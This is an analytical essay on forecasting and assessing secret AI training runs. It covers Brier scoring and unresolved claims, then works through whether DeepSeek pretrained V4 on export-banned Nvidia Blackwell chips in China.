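The forecasting researchers Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers (2014) accepted in *Judging political judgment* that the first study was a real advance, but worried about "apple-orange comparisons" with earlier research in which experts had done worse. Forecasts can differ greatly in difficulty. For example, most countries don't start a war in any given six months, so an analyst can get many such questions right by expecting things to stay as they are.

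The Canadian results show that analysts can use probability terms in a disciplined way, but those results can't simply be applied to undisclosed training runs. The Canadian unit often learned whether it had been right, but analysts of undisclosed runs learn this much less often and have no agreed base rate to start from. Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts*, note that even among intelligence organisations, most don't track their accuracy, so they don't know how good their forecasts are or which way they err.

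### A vague sentence rewritten

Before anyone can score a judgement, it has to be clear what would make it wrong. PHIA's *Common Analytical Standards* (2025) asks for judgements that evidence could in principle contradict, each with a hypothesis, a probability term and a timeframe. Consider this invented sentence:

> Several reports suggest that Company X may well be secretly training a very large model.

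It would be hard to prove this wrong. "May well" could mean anything from 20 to 80 per cent, and "very large" has no threshold. There is no date, so a run next year might seem to vindicate it. "Several reports" could all come from one person. An analyst with the necessary evidence could write this instead:

> As of 1 December 2026, it is unlikely (20–45 per cent, best estimate 35) that Company X used more than 10²⁶ FLOP to pretrain a single undisclosed model between 1 May and 31 October 2026. Confidence in this judgement is low because all three published reports may come from the same former employee, and nobody has verified that the company controls enough chips. Shipping records showing that 20,000 H100s reached the company by May would raise the estimate to about 65 per cent, while credible evidence that it had fewer than 10,000 would lower it to below 5 per cent.

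The chip numbers come from the hardware method. At 40 per cent utilisation, one H100 performs about 6.3 × 10²¹ FLOP in the 184 days from May to October, so the run would need nearly 16,000 H100s. The records would raise the estimate only to 65 per cent because a company with 20,000 could have carried out the run but might have used the chips for something else. With fewer than 10,000 and no other hardware, a run of this size would be practically impossible.

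The new version is longer, and some readers will find it less exciting, but readers can now dispute specific points, such as whether the three reports share a source. Dating the judgement also prevents the analyst from later taking credit for evidence that arrived in January.

### Scoring, and claims that nobody settles

The usual way to score a probability is the Brier rule. The analyst writes the outcome as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, subtracts it from the forecast, and squares the difference:

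Brier score = (forecast − outcome)²

Lower scores are better. The 35 per cent estimate scores (0.35 − 1)² = 0.42 if Company X carried out the run and 0.35² = 0.12 if it didn't. A perfect forecast scores 0, a forecast that is certain and wrong scores 1, and always answering 50 per cent scores 0.25. A single score shows very little, so analysts average the scores over many forecasts.

The rule also rewards honesty. Suppose an analyst believes that an event has probability p but states q. The expected score is:

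p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

Under the Brier score, where lower is better, an analyst who believes a claim has probability p but reports q should expect a score of (q − p)² + p(1 − p). The choice of q affects only the first term, which is smallest when q equals p. Someone who believes 70 per cent but writes 95 to sound decisive should expect a score of 0.27 instead of 0.21.

All this requires a known outcome, which secret runs often lack. A company may abandon a model without mentioning it, or release one without disclosing its compute. Even a release may not settle the exact claim. Releasing "Spud", for example, would not show whether OpenAI had finished pretraining it by late March, as reported.

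Real runs are easier to confirm than false rumors are to refute, so scores based only on settled claims can be badly misleading. In an invented example, an analyst gives each of 100 rumored runs a 60 per cent chance, and 40 of them are real. Later evidence confirms 30 of the real runs but refutes only 6 of the 60 false rumors.

| | Claims | Share that are true | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
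| Settled claims | 36 | 83% | 0.19 |
| All claims | 100 | 40% | 0.28 |

The analyst seems underconfident when judged on the settled claims, and does better than someone who always answers 50 per cent. Across all 100 claims, the analyst is overconfident and does worse than that person. But nobody could fill in the bottom row without knowing the truth about the 64 claims that remain open.

Analysts can reduce the problem by giving each logged claim a deadline. They can also forecast related facts that will become public, such as whether a power connection will go live by June or whether a company's next filing will mention a chip purchase. Good scores on these forecasts are some evidence of good judgement, though they don't show that the analyst is equally good at judging what a company does with the chips. Any published score should include the number of claims still open.

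## What does a full assessment look like? The chips behind DeepSeek V4

DeepSeek released its V4 model in April 2026 without disclosing which chips it was trained on. A US official had already claimed that the company used Nvidia's Blackwell chips in China, where American export rules bar them. Huawei then said its own chips were used for part of the training, and in November a research group found traces of Blackwell hardware in V4's published weights. An analyst can't count these accounts as independent evidence for the same claim, because they concern slightly different facts and some may share a source.

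### Defining the question

The question is whether DeepSeek pretrained V4 mainly on Blackwell chips located in China. "Mainly" means those chips supplied more than half of the pretraining compute.

NVIDIA lists 49 billion active parameters for V4-Pro and 13 billion for V4-Flash, the two versions of V4. If DeepSeek trained both on similar amounts of text, Pro took about 79 per cent of the pretraining compute (49 ÷ 62). The answer therefore depends mostly on which chips trained Pro, so a report about Flash alone isn't enough to settle it.

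Post-training needs a separate judgement because DeepSeek could easily have moved the model to other chips for that stage, and there is far less public evidence about it.

### The record, by date

In December 2025, The Information's *DeepSeek is Using Banned Nvidia Chips in Race to Build Next Model* (2025) reported that DeepSeek was developing its next major model with several thousand Blackwells. According to the six people with knowledge of the matter it cited, smugglers sent the chips to data centres in countries allowed to buy them, then took the servers apart and brought the pieces into China. Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025), published on 10 December, adds that the smugglers dismantled the servers after server companies had inspected the sites. According to China Money Network's *China’s AI Ambitions Test US Curbs on Nvidia Chips* (2026),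 Nvidia said that such smuggling "seems far-fetched" and that it had seen no evidence of it, and DeepSeek did not respond.

On 23 February 2026, a senior Trump administration official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained its latest model on Blackwell chips. Reuters' *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban* (2026) reports that the official thought the chips were "likely" clustered at DeepSeek's data centre in Inner Mongolia. The official would not say how the government knew this or how DeepSeek had obtained the chips.

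The official was firm about the type of chip but said only that the chips were "likely" at the Inner Mongolia site. The last paragraph of the Reuters article drops the "likely" and refers to US confirmation that DeepSeek used the chips there. PC Gamer's *DeepSeek has reportedly denied Nvidia and AMD early access* also puts the cluster there without the hedge.

Reuters also expected the model as soon as the following week, but DeepSeek released it two months later. It's unclear from the article whether the official supplied the expected date. Even if so, developers often postpone releases, so the error should only slightly lower our trust in what the official said about timing, and barely affect our trust in what the official said about chips.

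Accounts of the 24 April 2026 release disagree about Huawei's role. The Daily Star's *DeepSeek previews new V4 model, runs on Huawei chips*, citing Reuters, reports Huawei's announcement that its Ascend chips fully supported V4 and had done part of Flash's training. DeepSeek did not specify whether it had also used Nvidia chips. The newsletter post *The Middle Kingdom Moves* (aicentral, 2026) states without qualification that DeepSeek trained V4 on chips from Huawei and Cambricon, another Chinese chipmaker, and cites as support Huawei's confirmation that Ascend clusters had supported the model.

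The Daily Star's version is more credible because it distinguishes running a model from training it. NVIDIA points out that V4 also ran on Blackwell from the day of its release, but that doesn't show that it was trained on Blackwells either. Huawei's actual claim covers only part of Flash, and Flash took about a fifth of the pretraining compute.

A July 2026 report by a Huawei-led group concerned post-training, so it has little bearing on the question here. Kasanmascheff's *DeepSeek AI Model Files Point to Training on Nvidia Blackwell Chips* reports that on 22 July Michael Kratsios, the White House director of science and technology policy, accused another Chinese developer, Moonshot AI, of acquiring servers with GB300s, a type of Blackwell, and of using GB300s in Thailand. The accusation doesn't involve DeepSeek, but it suggests that a Chinese developer could have used Blackwells without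 bringing them to China.

### The traces in the weights

The first technical evidence came on 12 November from Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher who leads a small research group called Unemployment Labs. The group's *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell* uses only files anyone can download.

Before training, software fills a model with random-looking numbers. A number called a seed fixes their sequence. The software divides the work among many parallel workers on a chip, and the number of workers depends on the chip's design, so the same seed puts the numbers in different positions in the model on different chips. In a simplified example with 48 workers, the first worker fills positions 1, 49 and 97. With 40 workers, it fills positions 1, 41 and 81.

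Training changes most of these starting values, but some survive, such as those for tokens that never appeared in the training data. DePue searched for the seed and the number of workers that would reproduce the surviving values. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers allege DeepSeek, Kimi, and other Chinese AI models were trained* gives the processor counts that distinguish the chips: 132 for Hopper, 148 for the Blackwell B200 and B300, and 152 for the Blackwell GB200 and GB300.

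For V4-Flash, a physical B300 reproduced 445 of 469 selected rows of weights exactly. An H100 did not reproduce them, and changing the seed by one broke the match. The method also gave the right answer for all 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware. Coincidence is very unlikely. DePue searched about six trillion combinations and would expect the best chance match to reach about 8 standard deviations. The strongest result for each of the six Chinese models with Blackwell traces was at least 49 standard deviations.

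The evidence is weaker for V4-Pro, the version that matters more. Its traces match a GB200 or GB300, but DePue reports physical confirmation only for Flash and Moonshot's Kimi K3. An AMD chip with half its units switched off could leave the same traces. A difference in how Nvidia and AMD chips do arithmetic rules this out for Flash but not for Pro. DePue still considers AMD very unlikely, because all the chips creating the weights would have needed the same unusual setting.

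Outside checks are also incomplete. DePue says that senior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic verified his results, but he doesn't name them. Soha's *Phát hiện dấu vết chip NVIDIA Blackwell trong sáu mô hình AI* (2026) reports that the public code lacks the data for V4-Pro and that no outside group has fully repeated the tests on physical chips.

Even a perfect match identifies only the hardware that created the model's starting values. DeepSeek could have created them on Blackwells and then moved the model elsewhere, though developers normally create these values on the cluster that will train the model. A model can also carry traces of two chip generations. Moonshot's Kimi K2.7-Code, for example, has weights from the Hopper era with a small part that matches Blackwell. None of these traces show where the chips were located.

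#### One finding, many articles

Several outlets covered the finding, but all of them were relaying DePue, so a report like Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models* (2026) does not independently confirm it. Barik, in *Did China use export-banned Nvidia chips*, reports that five training runs needed about 12,000 Blackwells in total. The best estimates in Unemployment Labs' own table add up to between 6,600 and 9,250, so Barik's figure may come from a different version of the report.

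DePue estimates that V4-Pro would have needed 2,000 to 2,500 Blackwells for two to three months. That is consistent with The Information's "several thousand", but it doesn't confirm the smuggling report, because he calculated the number from the model's size and training data and assumed that it was trained on Blackwells.

### Grading the reports

The Admiralty grades below are the author's judgement on the evidence available in mid-November 2026, with separate grades for the type of chip and its location.

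| Source | Claim | Grade | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Information | DeepSeek used Blackwells to develop V4 | C1 | The weights are a separate source and support it |
| The Information | The chips were in China | C3 | Only the US official has reported the same, perhaps from the same origin |
| US official | DeepSeek trained V4 on Blackwells | F2 | The traces support this, but only for the start of training |
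| US official | The chips were in Inner Mongolia | F3 | It is plausible, but nobody has confirmed the site |
| Reuters' sources on early access | DeepSeek gave Huawei a head start on V4 | C3 | It fits Huawei's support for V4 on release day |
| Huawei | Its chips did part of Flash's training | C3 | Huawei should know, but nobody else has confirmed it |
| aicentral | DeepSeek trained V4 on Huawei and Cambricon chips | F5 | It conflicts with the traces and goes beyond Huawei's claim |
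| Unemployment Labs | Blackwells created Flash's starting values | F1 | People with no access to the method had already reported Blackwells |
| Unemployment Labs | Blackwells created Pro's starting values | F2 | Outsiders can't yet check the data |

The official and Unemployment Labs both get an F because neither has a record to judge. The lack of a record matters mainly for the official, because nobody outside the government can test the claim about Inner Mongolia, whereas anyone with the right chip can test Unemployment Labs' claim about Flash.

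The two claims about location get a 3 because little is known about any of the people behind them, though a less strict grader could give the claims a 2.

### Did the official confirm the earlier report?

Reuters described the official's statement as US government "confirmation" that DeepSeek had the chips, but that word seems to be Reuters' own. The Business Times' *China’s DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia’s best chip despite US ban* appears to be an earlier version of the same article. It calls the news "not previously reported" and doesn't mention The Information. The official doesn't refer to the December article in either version.

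The two accounts could share an origin. The official may have relied on a government summary of The Information's article, or the government may have spoken to some of the same six people. American officials may also have been among the six. In that case, the government would be repeating its own claim in the later report, much as the CIA's report on Niger came back to the agency as a question from the Vice President.

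Some details suggest that the two reports have separate origins. The official named a region, and Reuters presented the Inner Mongolia site as new. The official also gave no smuggling route, although someone repeating The Information's article could have given one. But an official may withhold a route for many reasons, and the place name could have come from general knowledge of where DeepSeek has a data centre. The author's estimate of a 60 per cent chance of a shared origin already takes both texts into account.

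#### What each party stood to gain

The official spoke during a debate in Washington over whether DeepSeek should be allowed to buy the H200, a less powerful Nvidia chip. Opponents of chip sales quickly used the claim. Chris McGuire, a national security official under President Biden, told Reuters that it showed why exporting any AI chips to China was dangerous. The official who made the claim declined to say how the news would affect the decision on H200s, so it isn't clear which side the leak was meant to help.

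DeepSeek had good reason to stay silent if it had used smuggled chips, since an admission could expose its suppliers and lead to penalties. It might also have kept quiet about chips it rented legally, to avoid drawing attention to an arrangement the US government could ban.

**Huawei** sells Ascend chips, which compete with Nvidia's, and would like customers to believe that Ascend can train a leading model. If most of Pro's training had run on Ascend chips, Huawei would have had a strong reason to announce it. Huawei claimed only part of Flash's training, which suggests that most of Pro's training ran on other chips.

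**Nvidia** risks legal liability if it helped banned chips reach China, and it wants permission to sell more chips there. Its statement that it had not seen evidence of smuggling would be true even if it had not looked hard for it.

DePue's former employer, OpenAI, competes with DeepSeek and has accused it of copying American models through distillation (training one model on another's output). This is a reason to check his work, but the numbers in DeepSeek's files are the same whatever his motives.

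### Analysis of competing hypotheses

Richards Heuer, a CIA officer, developed the analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) to stop analysts from settling on one explanation and collecting support for it. The analyst lists every reasonable explanation, then checks each piece of evidence against all of them. Evidence that fits every explanation doesn't help the analyst choose between them, even if it looks strong. The analyst tries to disprove the hypotheses and provisionally prefers the one with the least evidence against it. Finally, the analyst checks how far the result depends on a few pieces of evidence and names future events that would change it.

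In the table below, "older Nvidia chips" means Hopper or earlier chips in any country, so that the hypotheses don't overlap. The ratings are the author's.

| Evidence | Blackwells in China | Blackwells abroad | Older Nvidia chips | Mainly Huawei | Does it separate them? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blackwell traces in Pro and Flash | Fits | Fits | Against | Against | Strongly, except on location |
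| The Information's six people | Fits | Against | Against | Against | Yes |
| The US official | Fits | Weakly against | Against | Against | Only if independent |
| Pro's traces match GB200 or GB300 | Weakly against | Fits | Against | Against | Slightly, on location |
| Huawei claims only part of Flash | Fits | Fits | Fits | Against | Yes, for Huawei |
| Chinese developers rarely pretrain large models on domestic chips | Fits | Fits | Fits | Against | Yes, for Huawei |
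| DeepSeek's silence about its chips | Fits | Fits | Weakly against | Weakly against | Slightly |
| V4 runs on both Ascend and Blackwell | Fits | Fits | Fits | Fits | No |
| V4's weights use the FP4 format | Fits | Fits | Fits | Fits | Hardly |

Epoch AI's best guess, in *What we learned from 1604 Chinese AI job postings* (2026), is that Chinese developers often use domestic chips to run models but rarely to pretrain large ones. Hugging Face's audit of the 4,000 most-downloaded open models, *AI hardware choices are highly variable and sparsely disclosed*, recorded only one notable developer, Zhipu, using Huawei's Ascend chips. Few developers disclose their hardware, so the audit may have missed others.

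GB200s and GB300s usually come in racks of 72, which are harder to dismantle and move secretly than ordinary servers. This makes it slightly more likely that Pro was trained in a data centre abroad, but it is far from decisive, because Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia decries far-fetched reports of smuggling in face of DeepSeek training reports* describes smugglers taking apart an entire data centre rack by rack.

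The table leaves two serious candidates, Blackwells in China and Blackwells abroad. The two reports that most clearly distinguish between them both rely on unnamed people. In ACH, those reports would count as two items of evidence even if they had one origin, so the analyst has to correct for that separately.

#### The argument from FP4

One argument for Blackwell comes from how V4 stores its numbers. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeekV4 16T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance* describes published weights that use 4-bit numbers, in a format called FP4, for the model's experts and 8-bit numbers for its attention layers. Blackwell can calculate directly in FP4 and Hopper can't, so the format might seem to show that DeepSeek trained on Blackwells.

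But a developer can train at higher precision and round the weights to 4 bits later, or use the final stage of training to make the model tolerate rounding. OpenAI released its gpt-oss models in 2025 with 4-bit expert weights after training them on H100s, which are Hopper chips. Smaller weights also make a model cheaper to serve, whichever chips trained it. Huawei has also announced support for a 4-bit format on its Ascend 950. The FP4 weights are therefore only weak evidence for Blackwell, with a likelihood ratio of perhaps 1.1.

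#### Does ACH make analysts more accurate?

Intelligence agencies taught ACH for years before anyone tested it rigorously. In *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) randomly assigned 50 intelligence analysts to use ACH or not on a task whose correct probabilities were known. Those trained in ACH did not follow all its steps. The evidence that ACH reduced confirmation bias was mixed, and it may have made judgements less consistent and less accurate.

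Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy*, found that analysts using ACH were better at judging which information was useful, but their final probabilities were slightly less accurate than those of analysts who received no training and could work as they liked. The two papers share authors and may describe the same group of analysts, so it is safer to treat them as one experiment.

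Simple arithmetic worked much better. The researchers adjusted each analyst's probabilities to add up to 100 per cent across the competing hypotheses, then averaged them across analysts. Together these steps cut the average error by 61 per cent.

These results support using the ACH table to identify which evidence matters, which the trained analysts did well, but not using it to estimate a probability by counting the entries marked "against". A team assessing V4 should have each member independently write down probabilities for all the hypotheses, adjust them to add up to 100, and then average them across members. A single author has no other members' estimates to average, which is one reason to be cautious about the estimate below.

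### Two assumptions about independence

All the inputs in this calculation are the author's judgement.

The first estimate, based on the traces, is a 90 per cent chance that Blackwells did most of V4's pretraining, wherever they were located. The remaining 10 per cent allows for a switch to other hardware after pretraining began, the unchecked data for Pro, and a mix of chips in which no type did more than half the work.

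If DeepSeek used Blackwells, the odds that they were in China rather than another country start at 1 to 2, before counting either report about location. The starting odds favor another country partly because renting chips abroad is well established and seems to be legal. Stephen Wu, the founder of an investment fund, told the news agency AFP that export controls "restrict where a chip is shipped, not who uses it". The racks associated with Pro's traces also make a site abroad more likely.

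Smuggling clearly happens too, which keeps the odds from being longer. The Vanguard USA's *Study Links Six Chinese AI Models to Nvidia Blackwell Chips* (2026) mentions B300s found exposed on China Telecom's network. Fernholz's *Export-banned Nvidia chips are behind China's most powerful AI models* cites an Epoch AI estimate that about two million advanced chips entered China in 2024 and 2025 through schemes that hid their destination. That figure looks high, but DeepSeek would have needed only a few thousand chips.

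The Information's report gets a likelihood ratio of 4. Its sources were apparently right about Blackwells 11 months before the traces came to light, so at least some of them probably had real access. But someone who saw only the first stage of the scheme, when the chips were still abroad, might have guessed the rest. The official's report gets a ratio of 3 if it is independent and 1 if it isn't. The 3 is lower than The Information's 4 because the official said only that the chips were "likely" in Inner Mongolia.

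- Shared origin: 1/2 × 4 × 1 = 2, or 67 per cent. Multiplying by 0.90 gives **60 per cent**.
- Independent reports: 1/2 × 4 × 3 = 6, or 86 per cent. Multiplying by 0.90 gives **77 per cent**.

With a 60 per cent chance that the reports share an origin, the weighted average is 67 per cent. The starting odds matter about as much as independence does:

| Starting odds, China to abroad | Shared origin | Independent reports |
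|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | 45% | 68% |
| 1 to 2 | 60% | 77% |
| 1 to 1 | 72% | 83% |

### The judgement

Rounded to the nearest 5 per cent and stated on the American scale, the assessment reads:

> On evidence published by 16 November 2026, it is likely (55–80 per cent, best estimate 65) that DeepSeek ran more than half of V4's pretraining compute on Nvidia Blackwell chips in China. Confidence in this judgement is low because the evidence for the location comes from unnamed people in two reports that may share an origin. It is very likely (80–95 per cent, best estimate 90) that DeepSeek ran more than half of that compute on Blackwells, whether in China or elsewhere. Confidence in this second judgement is moderate because the technical evidence is strong for V4-Flash, but outsiders have not fully checked it for V4-Pro.

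Of the remaining 35 per cent in the first judgement, about 25 percentage points go to Blackwells abroad, 4 to older Nvidia chips, 3 to mainly Huawei chips and 3 to other possibilities. The evidence is too limited for a useful estimate of which chips were used for post-training.

The strongest objection is that DeepSeek used Blackwells, but outside China. No public shipping record, photograph or contract shows that DeepSeek had even one Blackwell in China. It could apparently have rented the same chips abroad without breaking the law, and the White House accused Moonshot of using GB300s in Thailand. A dissenter could also argue that the traces make the two reports seem more reliable than they should, since a source could be right about the chip without knowing where it was. Someone who starts from odds of 1 to 4 and assumes the two reports share an origin gets 45 per cent, and would write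 "roughly even chance" where the author writes "likely".

That is a reasonable position. The main reason not to adopt it is that the six people reportedly described how the chips entered China, which is harder to confuse with overseas rental than a bare claim that DeepSeek "has Blackwells". If several of them saw different stages of the operation, their agreement would justify a ratio above 4, but the article's opening doesn't give their roles.

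Court or customs records tracing at least 2,000 Blackwells to a DeepSeek site in China before V4's release would raise the estimate to about 85 per cent. A contract showing that DeepSeek rented a similar number abroad during the months of pretraining would lower it to about 15 per cent. If the official's claim turned out to be based on satellite images or supplier records, the two reports would be independent and the estimate would rise to 77 per cent. An outside replication of the V4-Pro result would mostly strengthen the second judgement, because it would not show which country the chips were in.
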